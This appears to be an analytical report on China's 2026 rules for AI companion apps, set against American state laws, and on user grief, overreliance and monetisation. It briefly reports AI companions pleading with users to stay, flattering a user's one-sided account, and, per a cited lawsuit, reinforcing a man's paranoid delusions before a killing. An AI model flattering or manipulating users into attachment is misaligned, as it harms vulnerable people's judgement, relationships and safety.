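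| Reminder during long use | Every two hours, about the time spent | Every three hours for known minors, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | Every three hours for all users, that they are not talking to a human |
| Suicide and self-harm | Soothing replies; for clear danger, assistance and a call to the guardian or emergency contact | A protocol to prevent harmful content and refer users to crisis services | A protocol to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to crisis services |
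| Main enforcer | The CAC and other government bodies | Injured users, through lawsuits | The state's attorney general |
| Money at stake | Fines of up to 200,000 yuan | Actual damages or 1,000 dollars per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal costs | Penalties of up to 15,000 dollars a day |

The American laws are much narrower. Neither bans flattery, requires a separate mode for minors or forbids an AI partner for a 17-year-old. California does require reasonable measures to prevent AI companions from producing sexually explicit images for known minors or telling them to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

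The largest practical difference is in what a provider must do when a user is in crisis. An American provider can comply by showing the user a hotline number, but a Chinese provider must also tell someone in the user's life. That call can bring help to a person who would never dial a hotline, though it could also be mistaken or unwelcome.

California's reporting rules are more open than China's. China's assessments cover more subjects, but only officials will read them. From 1 July 2027, according to CTILS, operators in California must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on matters such as their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The law also requires the reports to include the number of crisis referrals in the previous year, and it requires the office to publish the data online, which will let researchers compare companies.

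New York's penalties exceed the Chinese maximum after two days. In California, a single user would need about 28 violations at $1,000 each to match the Chinese maximum, and it is unclear whether each missed reminder counts as a separate violation. A class of 10,000 users with one violation each could claim $10 million, but each user would have to show an actual injury, which is difficult if the only failure was a missing notice.

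Much like the Measures, New York's law prescribes safeguards and leaves enforcement to a public official, so it does not fit the common contrast between Chinese regulation and American lawsuits. SB 243 also prescribes safeguards, and differs mainly in who can sue over them.

### Prescribed safeguards and lawsuits

The case for prescribed safeguards is strongest for small harms that affect many people. If a character's plea to stay keeps a million users talking for an extra minute, they lose nearly 17,000 hours in total, but no one loses enough to hire a lawyer. A regulator can order the company to remove the plea for everyone. Isolated people and children are also unlikely to sue, and some dependent users would defend the app.

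Claims about dependence are also hard to prove in lawsuits, because dependence has no agreed threshold and often has several causes. By contrast, a regulator enforcing the two-hour reminder only has to check whether the reminder appeared.

Supporters of liability reply that a company that has to pay for the harm it does will look for the best way to prevent it, including methods no regulator has thought of, while a prescribed list encourages companies to do what is on it. Yao Rong, an education professor at East China Normal University, warned in the People's Daily Overseas Edition (人民日报海外版) that pop-ups and a switch to a mode for minors do not by themselves mean a platform has met its responsibilities. Yao would also ask whether the product's design draws users into further interaction and whether the company acts effectively once it finds a risk. An American court can ask the same questions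 and make the company hand over its internal emails and test results.

Lawsuits also don't depend on a regulator's priorities. A CAC branch with limited staff may well put political content ahead of loneliness, but a bereaved family can still sue without anyone's permission.

The American cases show the strengths and limits of this approach. The mother of the 14-year-old who died in Florida in February 2024 sued Character.AI and Google. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, including claims that treated the app as a defective product. The parties settled in January 2026, almost two years after his death.

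董 and 汪 cite a lawsuit filed in California in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced a 56-year-old man's paranoid delusions before he killed his mother and himself. They use the case to argue that safety should come before growth when the two conflict, and that safety tests and protections for vulnerable users should be in place before a product is released.

A country can use both regulators and courts. Regulators are well placed to deal with exits, reminders, age checks and farewell messages, where the harm to each person is small and an inspector can test the product. Courts are better placed to deal with a death or a serious illness, where the facts are particular and the family needs compensation. By that division, the Chinese system is weakest in dealing with serious harm. The fine for a breach that contributes to a death is at most 200,000 yuan, and it goes to the state.

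### What users can claim in Chinese courts

The Measures create no new right to sue, but users keep their existing rights under China's Civil Code and other laws.

An injured user, or the family of a user who dies, can bring an ordinary tort claim. They must normally prove that the provider was at fault and that the fault caused harm. In a case Chinese media reported in January 2026, a user sued over false information about a university from a generative AI chatbot and lost. The Hangzhou Internet Court treated the chatbot as a service, to which this fault rule applies, and not as a product, for which a maker can be liable without fault.

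The Measures should make fault easier to prove. A family could argue that a careful provider would have followed Article 13, and that the provider they are suing ignored a clear statement of intent to commit suicide. A court need not treat a breach of a departmental rule as conclusive, but the rule is strong evidence of what the provider should have done. Xue similarly thinks providers should bear the main responsibility for preventing and monitoring risks, and would expect a provider to recheck the age of a user who had passed the first check but whose behaviour suggested they were a child.

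Chinese courts generally calculate compensation for a death as 20 years of average urban disposable income. At the 2024 national average of 54,188 yuan, that is about 1.08 million yuan, more than five times the maximum fine under the Measures. A court would reduce this amount if the provider was only partly responsible, as a provider usually would be in a suicide.

Evidence of the conversation itself is relatively easy to get. Article 16 lets users copy their chats, and the Personal Information Protection Law lets close relatives obtain a dead person's data for their own legitimate purposes, unless the person had arranged otherwise. But Chinese civil procedure has nothing like the American duty to hand over large numbers of internal documents, so a family could show what the character said but would struggle to show that the company had designed it to say such things. An official inspection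 might find evidence of such design, which is one way strong supervision would help private claims.

Several other claims depend on what went wrong:

- **Robots and toys.** The maker of a physical product is liable for injuries from a defect without proof of fault. If a doll's battery burns a child, the claim is straightforward. If the doll talks the child into something dangerous, the court must decide whether the conversation is part of the product.
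- **Personal data.** The company must prove that it was not at fault, so this is one of the easier claims to bring, though a user still has to show some loss.
- **Misleading sales.** A customer can claim three times the price, or at least 500 yuan, if a business commits fraud. Beijing News found 344 complaints about AI characters on a consumer platform by 15 July 2026. One user had bought an "AI girlfriend" membership that promised unlimited chat, and then had to upgrade to a more expensive one to get it. If the company deceived the user from the start, the minimum of 500 yuan would apply to any purchase under about 167 yuan.
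- **Children's spending.** Parents can generally recover payments by a child under eight. For older children, they can do so if the purchase did not suit the child's age and they never approved it. The schoolgirl who spent nearly 300 yuan over almost three years would probably not qualify, because a court might think that a reasonable sum for a teenager.

People can also sue over user-created characters that use their likeness. In a case that the Supreme People's Court publicised in 2022, an accounting app let users create "AI companions" with a celebrity's name and photographs. The Beijing Internet Court held the company responsible even though users had uploaded the pictures, because the company had designed the feature and encouraged the uploads. The claim came from the celebrity, not a user, but the same reasoning would make it hard for a companion app to blame users for a harmful character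 they had built with its tools.

China has a partial substitute for class actions when many people each suffer a small harm. Prosecutors can bring public-interest suits over the rights of minors or the misuse of personal information, and consumer associations can also bring some public-interest suits. For example, a prosecutor could sue the provider of an app that had offered virtual boyfriends to thousands of schoolchildren without their parents' knowledge.

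A claim for the loss of an AI companion is probably the hardest to win. The Civil Code allows damages for serious distress when someone deliberately or through gross negligence destroys an object of personal significance, such as a family's only photograph of a dead parent. A user might argue that deleting a character with two years of stored memories is similar, but the rule refers to a specific "thing", which a character on a company's server may not be. A company that gave the notice required by Article 20 would also have a good argument that it had done nothing wrong.

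## Overreliance on AI in China since July 2026

Press reports since July 2026 describe people who deeply felt the loss of an AI companion, though Chinese courts would probably not compensate anyone for such a loss. Other reports describe people who ask AI whether to change jobs, how to handle a roommate or how to finish their coursework. The Measures deal mainly with reliance on AI for company and mostly leave out reliance on it for answers and decisions, because Article 2 generally exempts tools built for those purposes.

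People who rely on AI for company may drift away from others and will suffer if the service closes. Relying on it for answers may lead them to act on a wrong one or lose the ability to work things out alone. A single conversation can involve both kinds of reliance. In People's Daily Online's *Young Chinese workers are turning to AI for emotional support* (2026), Tan Yingying, an internet company employee, describes showing an AI her chat record of a disagreement with a colleague. It answered, "You've done very well. Keep being yourself." This comforted her, but the AI was also judging the disagreement based only on the record she had chosen to share.

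Articles 10 and 18 may cover some reliance on an AI's answers, because both refer to "overreliance" (过度依赖) without limiting it to emotional reliance. A companion app might therefore have to respond to a user who lets a character make all her decisions. But Article 18 only requires a notice that the content is AI-generated, which does not indicate whether the advice is good.

### Grief for the closed characters

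Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (September 2026) profiles two users of Doubao. One of them, Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate from Kunming, had talked for about two years to a character based on Scaramouche, from the video game *Genshin Impact*. Soon after starting, she was spending more than five hours a day with it. She says it pulled her out of a spiral of self-doubt. She understood that the company had business and regulatory reasons for the shutdown, but thought its bluntness disregarded what users had invested.

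The other user, Chen, created a character in November 2025 based on an ex-boyfriend's personality and recorded voice. By the shutdown, she and the character had exchanged over 35,000 messages, roughly 145 a day. Sixth Tone describes this as an addiction that made her cling harder to the past. After the shutdown, she joined a rights-protection group, moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for a new version on another platform, but it never felt the same.

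*Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes Li Linlin, also 24, who cried for days over her AI boyfriend of two years. She may be the Li described above, in which case the two reports cover three users instead of four. The report also describes Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer who was not strongly attached. Song shares a common suspicion that the government wants women to give up virtual men and have children, but the Measures let adults keep virtual partners, which counts against this.

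The broadest evidence comes from *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of discussions on RedNote, a social platform popular with young city dwellers. The researchers searched for posts from 10 April to 10 August, used a language model to pick out 1,556 relevant ones, and sampled 120. Only 89 were still public when the researchers collected the full discussions, which included 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies.

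Many users found that saving a character's records did not restore the character. After a move, a companion might keep its name and affectionate language but lose memories of shared events or produce false ones. One user felt that they had lost their lover a second time. Another user could carry on naturally, with the details of earlier chats intact. Some kept their old accounts in case the companions returned. One said goodbye and resolved to rely on themselves.

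Users also set up support groups and helped strangers sort their chat histories. They disagreed about Maoxiang, which, like Doubao, belongs to ByteDance. Some called people who moved there traitors, and others urged users to give it bad reviews to put pressure on ByteDance. Maoxiang's users objected that bad reviews would endanger relationships that had nothing to do with Doubao's decision.

Yuan and colleagues interpreted these discussions and did not estimate how common grief was. People who felt relieved or indifferent had less reason to post. The missing posts may matter too, because 14 of 34 sampled posts written after the closures had disappeared, compared with 10 of 56 written before. It is unclear whether the users who wrote them or the platform removed them.

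No one outside the companies seems to know how many people lost a character. According to Sixth Tone, Doubao had over 8 million characters in May 2024, when it had 26 million monthly users. By June 2026 it had 382 million monthly users, but there is no newer count of its characters. Even tens of thousands of mourners could be a small share of the people affected.

### Dependence or the harm of closure

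Grief shows that a user was attached, but emotional dependence also requires harm to real relationships or daily life. Many people grieve for friends they were never dependent on. Chen's case is good evidence of dependence because the harm began before the closure. Li's heavy use, at five hours a day, is weaker evidence because the effects she describes are mostly benefits.

The evidence that closure hurt people is stronger, at least for the first weeks. They could also have been dependent, since the people who rely on a service most should be hurt most by losing it. Chen was probably dependent and then harmed by the closure, while Li was clearly hurt but may not have been dependent.

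It is harder to show that the abruptness itself harmed users, because they might have grieved as much after a year's notice. Comparing Doubao's users with Qwen's could help, because Doubao gave longer notice and let users view their data afterwards. If Qwen's users were doing worse several months later, the longer notice and data access probably helped Doubao's users, though the two groups may have differed from the start.

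Removing a character also does not necessarily end a user's reliance on AI. Chen looked for replacements at once and said she would be "very willing to pay" if Doubao reopened the feature. Reducing her use gradually might have served her better.

Many of the RedNote users rejected the idea that their attachment was unhealthy dependence. They argued that people turn to AI when they lack other support, so removing it leaves them with even less. That may be true of some users, but the AI could still have been making their isolation worse. Some would have accepted identity checks or reasonable charges to keep their companions. Others asked for longer notice, complete exports or read-only access to old chats. Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University researching AI companionship, also told Sixth Tone that platforms should give users ways to mourn, save memories and move characters. These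 requests are sensible because they would soften the loss without anyone having to decide which users were dependent.

### Adults who turn to AI before friends

General chatbots stayed open after the closures, and people continued to confide in them. China Daily's *Boundaries set for AI companionship* (2026), published in November, is built around three users in their twenties:

- Zhao Jie, an administrator in Beijing, told a chatbot about being bumped into on the subway before she told her boyfriend or a friend. For a time she felt anxious whenever she could not reach it, and she later returned to psychological counselling.
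- Wang Meili, a chemistry researcher, asked a chatbot for a hug while she waited weeks for a journal editor to reply.
- Zhang Dian, a doctoral student, uses AI for study and daily life as well as comfort, and is happy to spend more than ten hours a day with it.

Zhao comes closest to dependence as the MIT and OpenAI trial measured it, because she was distressed when she could not use the chatbot. Much of Zhang's ten hours may be ordinary work. The article does not date Zhao's dependence, and Zhang's main example, a car accident in Alaska, happened in December 2025. The article therefore does not show whether such reliance grew or shrank after July 2026.

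China Daily also cites a Tencent Research Institute survey in which 98% of respondents were willing to try AI companionship and nearly half would rather vent negative feelings to AI than confide in family or friends. The newspaper gives no sample size, and the survey had already been reported in April. Willingness to try AI companionship also does not show reliance on it.

China Youth Daily's *AI进入大学生社交圈：是“知心朋友”还是“新型代偿”？* (3 July 2026) reported a more informative survey, with 1,078 valid questionnaires, mostly from university students. Of the respondents, 23% said they often confided in AI without reserve. Asked why they talked to AI, 53% said it was always available, 46% said they had private feelings they were embarrassed to share with friends, and only 16% said they had no suitable friend to talk to. For most of these respondents, AI seems to compete with existing friendships more than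 it makes up for a lack of friends.

That competition may change how people treat each other. Zhang Xinyu, a teacher in Urumqi, told People's Daily Online that she has become less patient since she began talking to AI often. When someone is slow to follow her point, she sometimes thinks she might as well ask AI. Xu Ke, a clinical psychologist, describes a loop in which people get less practice with others, tolerate disagreement less and then rely on AI more. This is plausible, but a handful of interviews is not enough to test it. Xie Tian, a social psychologist at Wuhan University, wants employers to cut unnecessary overtime so that people have time for one another, which chatbot rules cannot make employers do.

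### Labels and paid secrets in companion apps

In the first days after the Measures took effect, a Beijing Daily reporter found the same faint AI labels on dozens of characters. Inside a chat, the only notice was a line of text with the picture. The reporter also called the number Xingye publishes for complaints about harmful content and heard a recording saying that the number's service was suspended.

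The faint labels are the clearest fault, since Article 18 requires "effective measures" to tell users that they are talking to an AI. The lack of further reminders in the chat is less clearly a breach, since the only reminder with a fixed time comes after two hours. The newspaper does not describe a session that long, so its test does not show whether that reminder worked. The dead telephone line may have been a temporary fault, but users had new grounds for complaint that week.

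Xingye's payments relate more directly to dependence. The app sold an "on this day" memory for 350 "diamonds", or 3.50 yuan, in addition to a character's 4-yuan secrets and its declaration of love. Users paid 250 to 400 diamonds each time they looked at the character's current state, private notes or secondary forum account. Someone who bought one 400-diamond item a day would spend 120 yuan in 30 days, nearly five times the price of a Maoxiang subscription, though the average paying user spends far less.

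The Measures do not ban such charges, but what the offers sell and when they appear raise a question under Articles 8(5) and 10. A paid secret relies on the same curiosity as the hint, used in the farewell experiments, that there was one more thing to say. The offer appears just as the user is getting interested, and it sells signs of closeness. The company therefore earns more as users grow more attached, so it has a motive to encourage attachment.

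To prove a breach of Article 8(5), a regulator would need evidence of dependence and damage to real relationships, not just a motive. A 4-yuan purchase is not evidence of either, since the user may simply want to know what happens next, as with online novels and games that sell the next chapter. A regulator would have a better chance under Article 10 because it concerns the provider's goals. The case would be strong if company records showed that the app aimed its offers at people who had just said they were lonely, but much weaker if everyone saw the same offer after ten messages. It is unclear from the newspaper's account which happened.

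Industry commentator Zhang Shule told Beijing Daily that these apps use the methods of games but are not subject to the licensing and anti-addiction rules that games face. He proposed allowing subscriptions at clearly stated prices and temporarily banning "free to start, pay to unlock" for characters that push users to spend. With a subscription, the company would have no reason to release secrets only as users pay, though it would still want users attached enough to renew.

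### Reliance on AI for answers and decisions

Most of the Chinese figures on reliance on AI for answers concern students. China Youth Daily's *超九成受访大学生将AI作为“全能学伴”* (10 July 2026) reports the results of 1,032 valid questionnaires about study. Three other surveys covered school pupils or new undergraduates. People's Daily's *15岁女生因情绪问题就医，反复提到“至关重要的朋友”，竟然是AI？* (2026) reports one by the China National Academy of Educational Sciences. A People's Daily commentary, *别被“遇事不决问AI”困住* (2026), cites one by Fudan University, and Shangguan News' *警惕AI过度依赖* (2026) cites one by the Communist Youth League.

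| Survey | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| China Youth Daily, July 2026 | 1,032 university students | 49% habitually rely on AI when stuck and do not want to work the problem out themselves |
| Fudan University, reported September 2026 | New students of 2026, number not given | Nearly 80% use AI habitually |
| Communist Youth League, reported November 2026 | Minors, number not given | 78.5% have used AI for study, creative work or entertainment |
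| Academy of Educational Sciences, summer 2025 | More than 320,000 pupils | 85.6% have used AI to do homework, apparently in central and western China |

Only the first row measures something close to overreliance, because people can use AI often without deferring to it. The students' other answers make that row look less alarming. Just 11% used AI's text with few or no changes, while 62% either took only ideas from it or wrote the core of the work themselves. But 44% thought their own skills, such as problem solving and writing, were gradually declining.

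These are students' own impressions, and the newspaper does not explain how it recruited them. Its interviews with two students are more concrete. Song Haoyun, an English major who practised speaking only with AI, often stalled when talking to people and lost many marks in a test of basic skills. Liu Jiahao, who studies aircraft manufacturing, copied AI-generated code for an assignment and got results that did not match the measurements.

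In the same survey, 57% of respondents said they had come across wrong or outdated answers. It is partly reassuring that they noticed, but unnoticed errors matter most for overreliance, and a questionnaire cannot measure those. Researchers could measure them by giving students a set of AI answers, some deliberately wrong, and recording how often the students accepted the wrong ones. Testing the same students without AI some months later would show whether their skills had really declined.

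Students also take personal problems to AI. In China Youth Daily's survey on social life, 74% asked it for advice on social or emotional matters, and 45% had asked for help with wording, such as how to reply to a message. Yang Yu, a student in Lanzhou, could not sleep because his roommate played games late at night. AI drafted three ways to raise the subject and predicted the roommate's objections. Yang used the mildest version, and the two agreed on quiet hours. Relying heavily on AI helped him here, but it may leave him less able to manage the next quarrel without a script, a risk the survey did not examine.

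The reports on workers are based on interviews. Zhang Xinyu, the teacher in Urumqi, asked AI whether to leave her secure public-sector job, and it advised her to stay and explore a side business. She does not necessarily follow its advice, but feels clearer and less anxious afterwards. Zhang Dian sent his car rental contract to an AI after his accident because he did not understand the local law or insurance procedures. Both wanted comfort as well as information, and neither account shows that they gave up their own judgement.

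杨's account of Chen Xiulan, the retired teacher who asks AI about her diabetes and medicines, is also a single case, and 杨 does not describe what Chen does with the answers. A useful study would record whether patients had changed a dose or put off seeing a doctor because of a chatbot, and compare the chatbot's advice with their medical records.

### The official response to reliance on answers

Chinese authorities have treated reliance on AI for answers mainly as a matter for schools. National guidance from 2025 bars primary pupils from using open-ended AI generation on their own, but People's Daily found that many parents had never heard of the guidance. In the Academy's survey, only 18% of parents and 14% of teachers thought that pupils commonly used AI.

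The government also wants more AI in education. In April 2026, the same month the five bodies issued the Measures, the Education Ministry and four other departments published an "AI + education" plan. According to Guangming Daily's *当AI无所不答，大学如何“智”变* (2026), the plan adds AI to teachers' qualification exams and aims to integrate AI deeply into education by 2030. Limiting AI friends while promoting AI tutors is consistent in principle, but children can use the same chatbot for both. One Beijing pupil told People's Daily that she could only ask about homework in minor mode, so the setting limits companionship but not reliance on AI for answers.

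Shangguan News warns that relying too heavily on AI for homework or as a confidant can do hidden harm to children's development. Universities have begun to write their own rules. Tsinghua, for example, requires teachers and students to mark what AI helped to produce. In the China Youth Daily survey on study, 83% of students thought such rules necessary, while nearly 60% said their own university had only mentioned the subject verbally.

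### The missing comparison before and after 15 July

No published study seems to have measured dependence on AI in China both before and after the Measures took effect. Yuan and colleagues' data covers both periods, but it consists of posts about the closures by different people. The two student surveys were published in the two weeks before 15 July, and there are no earlier interviews to compare with those published since. It is therefore unknown whether adults have become less dependent, whether they now rely on something else, or how the people who lost characters were doing by December.

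The student surveys could serve as a baseline if China Youth Daily repeated them with the same questions and recruited students in the same way. Comparing different surveys can make it look as if AI use changed a lot when it may not have. In the China Youth and Children Research Center's 2025 survey, 61.7% of pupils had used AI, and 71% chose homework as one of their uses. If the second figure refers to AI users, about 44% of all pupils had used AI for homework, roughly half the share that the Academy found in the same year.

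Timing is another difficulty because the Measures took effect during the summer holidays, when students have more free time and less homework. Comparing June with August would mix the effects of the rules with those of the season. Some companies had also changed their apps weeks before the Measures took effect. A good comparison would use a baseline from before April 2026, when the final text appeared, and a follow-up from the same months a year later.

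Models and habits change so fast that a comparison group would be valuable. MiniMax could supply one, because it runs Xingye in China and Talkie abroad. If long sessions fell on Xingye after July 2026 but not on Talkie, the Measures would be a likely cause. The company would have to separate the two apps' figures. It would also have to ask users about their friendships and their distress when away from the app, because someone who spends less time on Xingye may be confiding in a general chatbot instead.
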